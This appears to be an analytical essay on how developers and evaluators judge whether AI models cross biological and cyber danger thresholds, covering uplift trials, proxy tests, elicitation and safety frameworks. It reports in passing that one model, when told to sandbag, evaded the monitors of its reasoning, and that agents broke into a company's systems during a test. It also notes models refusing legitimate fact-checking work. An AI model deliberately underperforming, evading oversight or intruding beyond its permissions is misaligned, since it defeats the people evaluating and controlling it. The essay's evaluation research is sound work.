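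The 29 people who reached the last step were not a random sample of the 60, so we cannot conclude that 41% of everyone would have succeeded with good advice. Those 29 had recognised a good answer or had known what to ask, and people who are careful at the computer may well be careful at the bench too. The others might have done worse even with the right plan.

Hypothetical figures show how much this could matter. If 41% of the other 31 people would also have succeeded with perfect advice, the total would have risen from 12 to about 25, or 32% of the arm. If only 20% of them would have succeeded, the total would have been about 18, or 23%. The bias could also run the other way, because some participants may have found the right combination only near the end and run out of time. In that case, 41% understates what they could do with longer at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that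 the rate "could be as high as 41%".

The table describes only the people with models, and their wrong choices count against the models only if the internet arm chose better or a better model would have prevented them. Hong and colleagues found that both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates, but they used the original count, which the reanalysis showed to be too generous. The conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice, so poor manual skill alone can't explain the low success rate.

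Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely, but they infer it from the quality of the advice. A correct answer raises p1 only if a novice asks for it, believes it and carries out the work, and a new trial is needed to measure that.

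### Trials on computer-based tasks

The gains were much larger on tasks that people can finish at a computer, with models of about the same age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems from eight sets. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

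With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, but they still got most of the answers wrong. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is limited evidence about expertise.

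The eighth set shows how the baseline affects a result. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the method behind the task. Average scores were then 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which is statistically no difference. The researchers suspect that the paper removed most of what a model could have added, since participants no longer had to find the key source. (They also left a required part of the prompt out by accident, and some models refused to answer, so this set is the weakest of the eight.)

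The design has other limits. Ten people from fields outside science answered all the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but we learn less about novices in general from many answers by ten people than we would from a few answers by each of a hundred. The other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one programming task each, in a randomly assigned condition.

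The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On another set, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices could have improved a good deal by copying the best model's answer, if they knew which model was best. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave conflicting answers.

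The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found the full set of questions posted online, as also happened with one other set. The researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early to limit the effect, but the result is still not strong evidence that people improve on what models can do.

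An uplift trial therefore measures a model and its users together, so p1 is not a fixed property of the model. METR makes the same point about the laboratory trial. p1 can rise without a new model if users learn to get more from the existing ones or someone builds an easier interface. A trial with untrained users may understate what they could achieve with the same software a year later.

The results of the two trials can both be correct. A novice can succeed at the computer-based tasks by accepting a correct answer from the AI, but in the laboratory a correct answer is only the start of several weeks' work. Neither result is therefore a good guide to the other setting, and "AI triples novices' performance in biology" and "AI does not help novices in biology" would be equally misleading summaries.

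Among the participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This suggests that refusals rarely hindered this kind of work, but it is weaker evidence than a test of whether the safeguards work, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them.

### Trials of planning

Most earlier public trials tested planning and finding information, rather than laboratory work or exam questions. In early 2024, RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper, and OpenAI gave tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Neither trial found a statistically significant improvement from the models of the time. In OpenAI's trial, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations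 old. RAND's participants also had to work around refusals, which may have hidden some of what the models could do.

Anthropic has used a similar design in its own trials, which ask participants to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group has only the internet, and another also has Claude. Anthropic says that measuring AI's usefulness requires comparing it with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

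The trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days on their plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the version of Claude tested had no safeguards and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. The institute looked at seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

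Zhang and colleagues call the gain in these trials notable and count it among the reasons Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the step a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*) and did not claim that the model had definitely reached the threshold.

Caution was reasonable, because groups of this size are too small to estimate a ratio precisely. In an invented example, nine people in each group produce plans. The average score is 25% without the model and 60% with it, and individual scores typically differ from their group's average by 20 points. The gain is 35 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 55. Even if we treat the control group's 25% as exact, the ratio of the two averages could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.2. A developer whose danger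 threshold was a ratio of 2.5 could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

A plan's score also differs from its chance of success. If a grader awards marks for each step, a plan can score 60% and still contain an error that would make it fail. Doubling the score might leave the chance of success at zero or raise it from almost nothing to a serious level, depending on which steps improved. The ratio of the two scores is the same in both cases, and it is also subject to the ceiling.

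*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial with 2026 models in which people worked on a virology problem. Average scores ranged from 27% of the available marks in the control group to 68% with a version of Mythos Preview set up to do longer tasks on its own. That is a gain of 41 points, or a ratio of 2.5. With a baseline of 27%, the highest possible ratio is 3.7.

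Graders also counted critical failures in each answer. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. If a single critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, the typical plan still failed despite the much better score. The participants in this series of trials were biologists with doctorates, and the work was on paper, so the figures can't replace the laboratory results for novices, but they show that planning help improved between two models from the same year.

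### How quickly a result ages

Active Site's trial began to go out of date before it finished. METR counted four launches of new frontier models while the trial was running. The model arm received GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the last session, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By the time the reanalysis appeared that November, the models participants had used for most of the trial were well over a year old.

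Developers can't wait for trials of this length. METR puts the usual gap between the end of training and the planned release at days or a few weeks, while the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's figure of $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions.

The success rate with models, p1, describes the models of mid-2025 and how people used them then, but the success rate without AI, p0, should stay roughly valid for as long as the tasks, the participants and the non-AI internet remain similar. Before the trial, people disagreed considerably about what novices could do without help, and METR considers the measured baseline one of its main contributions. A later trial would still need its own control group for a fair comparison, but its designers could use the expected success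 rate from this baseline to choose the number of participants.

METR proposes running a large trial of several models about every six months and using quick automated tests for releases in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests still predict what people can do with the models. The plan works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it wouldn't work for models that people have already downloaded. METR suggests that a trial could run continuously if decisions required constant evidence, with new participants starting as new models come out.

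## How do evaluators decide whether a threshold has been crossed?

Since uplift trials are too slow for most releases, developers usually judge a new model by tests it takes on its own, such as sets of questions or hacking exercises. These tests don't measure what a person could do with the model in the real world. Evaluators have to infer that from the model's score, and each step of the inference can be wrong.

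### From a threat scenario to a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra in September, describes the steps for biology. OpenAI considers a novice with basic technical training who tries to make a known biological weapon. It hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for such a person is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. A model reaches the written threshold, High, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

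OpenAI looks for that kind of help with *proxy tests*, which measure something easier to observe that should go along with the dangerous capability. For High, these are four sets of questions about laboratory work. For each set, OpenAI chooses a score in advance as a sign of danger, which it calls an *indicative threshold*. On three of the sets, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who outscores 80% of other experts. On the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

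| Proxy test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above three of the four thresholds if its refusals count as correct answers, and above two if they don't.

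The scores then go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for the slower studies. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in biology, and said that laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

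### What passing and failing show

A *rule-out test* is easier than the real threat, so any model that could help with the real threat should pass it. A model that fails must be below the threshold, but a model that passes could be on either side, and this test can no longer rule the threshold out. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim a length may or may not be able to.

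Real tests are imperfect, so a result changes the probability that a model is above the threshold but doesn't settle the question. Suppose evaluators start by giving a new model a 10% chance of being above it. The table uses invented pass rates to show what they should believe after three different tests.

| Test | Pass rate of models above the threshold | Pass rate of models below it | Chance of being above after a pass | Chance of being above after a fail |
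|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rule-out test | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Test that nearly every model passes | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Badly run test | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

With the good test, a fail reduces the chance that the model is above the threshold from 10% to under 1%. A pass raises it only to 26%, so the model is still probably below the threshold. Whether 26% is high enough to act on depends on how bad it would be to act if the model is below the threshold, compared with not acting if it is above.

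Evaluators can wrongly judge a model to be above or below the threshold. Let q be the chance that it is above, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and L the extra harm if necessary safeguards are missing. Safeguards are worth having if q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, which means that q must be greater than C / (C + L). If L is twenty times C, the dividing line is about 5%. The result of the good test therefore determines the decision, because q is 26% after one result and 0.8% after the other. The other two tests don't affect the decision, because q stays above 5% whether the model passes or fails.

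This arithmetic favours caution, but unnecessary safeguards can hinder legitimate research. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model Turner tried refused some of the work because of its subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand. Still, a developer can remove safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack or get back a stolen copy of the model.

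### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 322 virology questions in OpenAI's set come from SecureBio, which calls them the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to OpenAI, the 36 experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to its threshold of 31%.

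Astra's 55.8% is about two and a half times the expert average, and guessing can't explain it. Someone answering at random would get every statement right once in 16 attempts on a question with four statements, and once in 1,024 on a question with ten. But the gap in skill may be smaller than it looks, because under all-or-nothing scoring a moderate improvement in judging single statements can more than double the score. If a question has six statements and a person judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 23%. At 91% per statement, it is about 57%.

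There are also good reasons to doubt that a model that beats experts on this test could replace one in a laboratory. Each test question states the problem, gives the relevant facts and lists the possible answers. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to tell the model and carry out its advice, and keep doing so for weeks. The trials described earlier support this doubt, though they had different participants. With 2025 models, novices beat the expert average on this same test, but very few finished the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory.

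The Virology Capabilities Test is still a sound way to rule out dangerous capability, because a model that scored 5% would probably give a novice little help with laboratory problems. But a score of 56% doesn't establish whether a model would help a great deal or only somewhat, and OpenAI's precautionary verdict reflects that uncertainty.

### When a test stops being informative

A test is *saturated* when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish between them. Models could still score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the test is now of little use for judging the High threshold. If the next model scores 70%, it will be above 31%, as Astra already is, so the verdict will be the same. OpenAI is considering retiring its tests of tacit knowledge and of errors in unpublished procedures because they may be saturated. For cybersecurity, it has already retired two tests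 that it used for the High level.

Models that score about the same on a set of questions can still differ on longer tasks. SecureBio found that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored about the same on a set of questions about human pathogens (65.9% and 66.5%). But when asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

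OpenAI now has four harder tests for the Critical threshold in biology, which covers helping experts develop new threats and completing work without people. Models mostly have to predict the results of real experiments, and three of the tests use unpublished data. Astra fell short on all four. Its closest result was a correlation of 0.528 between its predictions and the measurements, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 on the same test. Because models still fail these tests, the tests can still help rule out the Critical level.

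A harder test is of limited use until someone decides what score would be worrying. OpenAI says that setting the thresholds for its three newest tests is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. By November 2026, OpenAI was also testing how much of a simulated laboratory project a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could carry out alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indicative threshold for that test yet.

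### Did the testers see everything the model can do?

Failing a test shows that a model is below the threshold only if the model couldn't have passed. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better instructions, more time, suitable tools or extra training. If testers do this badly, a dangerous model can fail. In the badly run test above, a model that failed still had a 7% chance of being above the threshold.

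The amount of elicitation needed depends on what an attacker could do. For example, OpenAI says testers should try additional training if it plans to release the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded the weights could also train the model further.

Testers also need to remove or allow for the model's refusals, because a low score with the safeguards on could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it declined to use it. If an attacker tricked the model into answering, or stole the weights and trained the refusals away, only a lack of ability would still protect anyone. The test is also meant to decide which safeguards the model needs, so assuming that they work would be circular. Developers test the safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for instance, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help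 with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whether Astra crossed the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how its refusals are scored. Its two scores imply that it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and declined 16, counting responses that deliberately left out part of the answer as refusals. The threshold was 48 correct answers, so Astra was below it if every refusal counts as a failure and above it if every refusal counts as a success. OpenAI uses the higher score as a conservative upper bound. That seems reasonable here, since Astra was right on 86% of the questions it answered and would have reached the threshold with 10 correct answers to the 16 it declined.

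Evaluators can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which is trained not to refuse. OpenAI trained one and used it in its tests for the Critical level in biology, where refusals would otherwise be common. But the extra training can change more than refusals. On one of the new tests, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher score.

Neither method helps if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. This result weakens the argument that a failed test proves a lack of ability, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to.

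### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide what to do about a model that it could no longer place clearly below a threshold. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Earlier Claude models had ASL-2 safeguards, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and protection against opportunistic theft. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that these safeguards also applied to any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

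Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards. But that model had shown some improvement on proxy tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. It therefore began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them.

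Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and better at using tools. Some outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

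Most of this evidence is about how much Opus 4 gained over its predecessor, and none of it establishes that Opus 4 was above the threshold. The gain was still relevant because the predecessor was already getting closer to the threshold, so it was hard to maintain that a clearly better model was still far below it. Anthropic kept testing Opus 4 and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if ASL-3 turned out to be unnecessary.

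By Anthropic's account, the new classifiers had moderate drawbacks. They would sometimes block legitimate work and needed some extra computing power, but they covered only biological weapons at first, and organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions from some of the blocking. Given these moderate drawbacks, even a fairly small chance that Opus 4 was above the threshold would justify the decision.

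### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firmer verdict on Astra's hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it said that it could not rule out the Critical level. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and the views of experts, but published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

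Acting before the verdict was final disrupted OpenAI's work and increased its computing needs. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Some of the disruption came instead from an incident in July, when other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks as a result.

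OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on September 1. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but broke in using a different published flaw, which it reproduced from its training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

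OpenAI's own security experts then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the software's source code and standard tools, but no ideas about how to proceed. OpenAI reports that Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in an operating system and used one of them to give an ordinary user full control, within 12 hours.

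Results from the security company Irregular were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's reading of "many hardened real-world critical systems" in its definition of Critical seems the better one. A model that can break into one browser and one operating system with no guidance, in under two days each, could probably break into others. Someone could reasonably object that two systems are not many and that Irregular's results point the other way, but failing one set of tests does not rule out success with more time.

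The two cases also show why evaluators can reach clearer verdicts in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can let a model attack real software in isolation and see whether it succeeds, without relying on a proxy. They can't safely let a novice try to make a biological weapon. That is why Astra's biology rating stayed at High only as a precaution, while OpenAI rated its hacking ability Critical outright.

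### Are the thresholds too vague?

If the evidence on Astra could have supported either verdict, critics can argue that the thresholds don't constrain developers much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers concluded that commitments this vague make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its promises.

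Anthropic faced a similar complaint about Claude Opus 4. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, but its policy did not publicly define ASL-4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The reply explained the change but did not give outsiders a definition they could use to check the claim.

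The developers' main reply is that the tests are too unreliable to be the only basis for a verdict. OpenAI says that its verdicts reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound each test is. Anthropic says that dangerous capabilities are inherently hard to evaluate, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. The results above support them to some extent. Anyone writing a mechanical rule would have to decide whether to count 16 refusals as correct answers, and the rule would have accepted a perfect ExploitBench score that probably depended partly on memory.

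But the need for judgment is no reason for outsiders to trust the people exercising it, who work for the company that wants to release the model. In both cases here, the developer was unsure and chose stronger safeguards. That is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show what either company would do if caution were much worse for its business.

Before testing begins, a developer could publish which scores would lead it to which verdict. It could still use its discretion to make exceptions, as long as it explained them. OpenAI partly does this with its indicative thresholds. However, it published the thresholds for the three newest biological tests in the same document as Astra's scores, and it expects to change them as it learns more.

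## Why do separate gains not add up?

Each of OpenAI's proxy tests covers one part of a longer task. If a new model does better on several of them, adding up the gains usually gives the wrong estimate of its improvement on the whole task, because how much each gain helps depends on how the parts fit together and on what else has already improved.

### Five steps in a row

Suppose a task has five steps, a novice has an independent 50% chance of completing each, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. A model that raises the chance at one step to 90% brings this to 5.6%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. A model that raises the chance at all five steps to 90% brings it to 0.9⁵, or 59%, a gain of 56 points. Adding up the five single-step gains would give only 12.5 points.

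| Steps at 90% | Chance of finishing | Gain from the latest improvement | Chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | | |
| One | 5.6% | +2.5 points | 1.8 |
| Two | 10.1% | +4.5 points | 1.8 |
| Three | 18.2% | +8.1 points | 1.8 |
| Four | 32.8% | +14.6 points | 1.8 |
| Five | 59.0% | +26.2 points | 1.8 |

Every improvement multiplies the chance of finishing by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. The gain in percentage points depends on how high the chance already was, so the same improvement adds 2.5 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes last. If the threshold is 20%, the novice is still below it after three improvements and passes it with the fourth, even though the fourth multiplies the chance by the same 1.8 as the others.

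Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If s₁ to s₅ are the chances of success at the five steps and P is the chance of finishing, then log P = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log s₅. Each improvement adds log 1.8 to log P, whatever the order. That is 0.85 doublings per improvement and 4.24 for all five, or a factor of 18.9.

An evaluator can therefore add up relative gains on a logarithmic scale, as long as every step has to succeed and the steps are independent. The evaluator then has to convert the total back, because harm depends on the number of successes, not its logarithm. In a thousand attempts, the first factor of 1.8 adds 25 successes and the last adds 262. The method also doesn't work if a step is impossible, because zero has no logarithm.

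Economists call this pattern the O-ring model, after a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's summary that if automation makes some steps in a chain more reliable, the remaining steps become more valuable.

A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake falls to 50%. If the steps are independent and the model never corrects an error, the number is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is its accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy the model completes about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model can now complete tasks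 ten times as long.

### Bottlenecks, substitutes and saturation

A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the chance of finishing the whole task. If the novice has a 1% chance at the fifth step and 50% at each of the other four, the chance of finishing is 0.06%. Raising the other four to 90% brings it only to 0.66%, and even perfecting them would bring it to just 1%. If the fifth step is impossible, improving the others adds nothing. But the improvements still matter if something later raises the fifth step to 90% too, because the chance of finishing then rises from 0.66% to 59%. Without them, it would have risen only to 5.6%.

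The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen something like this in its *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that AI models try to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called Cooling Tower, meant to test attacks on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so its failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

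AISI's other range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version finished in 6 of 10. The increase from 16 to 22 steps looks moderate, but it took the model from never finishing to sometimes taking over the network. (Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version really is twice as reliable.)

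These results allow a rough check on the simple formula. If all 32 steps were equally hard and every attempt ended at its first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would complete all 32 about 22% of the time, and a model averaging 22 steps would do so about 46% of the time. The observed rates were 0% and 30%. A few unusually hard steps late in the chain would explain the shortfall, but it might also be due to chance.

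Evaluators can look for bottlenecks before choosing tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends collecting representative attacks and finding the stages attackers find hardest, partly by asking experts how much each phase cost in past cases. A large gain at a stage that was already easy changes little. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity reflects the same idea. As Jackson and colleagues quote it, a model can reach the threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Whether a model does so depends on the rest of the attack as well as on the model.

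Alternative routes to the same result are *substitutes*, and their combined gain is usually less than the sum of their separate gains. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Adding the two chances gives 60%, which counts twice the 9% of cases in which both would work. If both routes fail for the same reasons, the chance stays at 30%. It reaches 60% only if the two never work in the same case. When routes are independent, their chances of failure multiply, so the logarithms of those chances add.

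Two chatbots with much the same knowledge are largely substitutes for each other. A model can also substitute for a document, such as the scientific paper that every participant received for one task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

Saturation shrinks gains in success rate near 0% as well as near 100%. An improvement from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by nine. The same increase in odds raises a 1% chance only to 8.3%, and a 99% chance only to 99.9%. Near 0%, most people who get some help still fail, and near 100%, few failures are left to prevent. A test in either range can therefore show a small gain from a model that would make a large difference on a moderately difficult task.

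Even equal ratios can represent unequal gains. METR expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

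### How should the credit be divided?

Suppose a novice succeeds 4% of the time alone, 10% with an AI model, 8% with a specialised software tool, and 30% with both. Together the model and the tool add 26 percentage points. If we add the model first, it gets credit for 6 points and the tool for 20. If we add the tool first, it gets credit for 4 and the model for 22. The model's share of the total gain is 23% in one order and 85% in the other, and no measurement can settle which is right. The same would be true if the user received training instead of the software tool.

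One solution is to average each improvement's gain over every possible order of adding the improvements. This average, called the *Shapley value*, is 14 points for the model and 12 for the tool. In the five-step example, it is about 11 points for each improvement. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a decision. If the developer withdraws the model and everyone keeps the tool, success falls by 22 points, not by the model's Shapley value of 14.

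A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore count the model last, which amounts to using a moving baseline. This carries the danger of risk creep. It also gives an odd result when a model and a tool work well together, because withdrawing either one would remove most of the gain. The two effects, 22 and 20 points, sum to 42, which is more than the 26 points that the model and the tool add jointly.

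Some evidence from ordinary work suggests that the value of AI at one step depends on the steps around it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that firms can leave to people, do with AI help, or hand over to AI in unbroken chains. In their model, a firm can benefit from giving AI a step that people do better if the steps on either side are already part of such a chain. Consistent with this, their data show that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. The study is about how firms organise work, not whether attacks succeed, but it gives a reason not to judge a model from a list of separate skills.

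### Gains from outside the model

Some capability gains arrive after the developer has finished testing a model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three groups. The same model can improve because it gets more computing power while it works on a problem, because someone builds better software around it, or because it gains access to something its developer never had, such as classified data.

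Using more computing power when a weaker model runs can help it catch up. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their example of better software is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and was the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

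AISI's tests show how much a limit on computing can lower a model's results. In its set of shorter hacking problems, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses only simple software around the model. This keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest problems on every attempt with that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On the cyber ranges, where the limit was 100 million tokens, AISI expected that a larger budget would have improved the results further.

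AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues argue that a better base model can multiply the gains from elaborate software, while simple aids matter less as models improve. Elaborate software and a strong model are like the multiplying steps described above, while a simple aid is more like a substitute for ability the model now has. A developer that measured how much a piece of software added to last year's model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much it adds to this year's.

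One could reasonably object that the base model is still the bottleneck, since most of the striking results from added software have come from models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues answer that even if added software and computing don't raise the highest level of capability anyone can reach, they let more people reach dangerous levels. This seems right, but it concerns the number of capable attackers more than the capability of the best system. It also doesn't establish how much margin a developer should leave below a threshold.

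Even thorough elicitation before release therefore can't show how capable a model will be later, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers retest released models when new techniques appear. The harm a model can do also depends on which other models people can use with it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models judged safe individually can be more harmful in combination.

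### When the steps are not independent

The five-step calculation assumed that success at one step is unrelated to success at another. The most obvious reason to doubt this is that people differ in skill. Suppose half of a group of novices have a 90% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but 29.5% of the group finish all five steps, rather than 3.1%, because the same people tend to succeed at each step.

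Now suppose a model raises the weaker half's chance of success at one step from 10% to 90%. The group's average at that step rises from 50% to 90%, as before. But the share who finish rises by only 0.004 percentage points, because the people who gained still usually fail at each of the other four steps. An evaluator who measured each step separately and multiplied the averages would have predicted a gain of 2.5 points.

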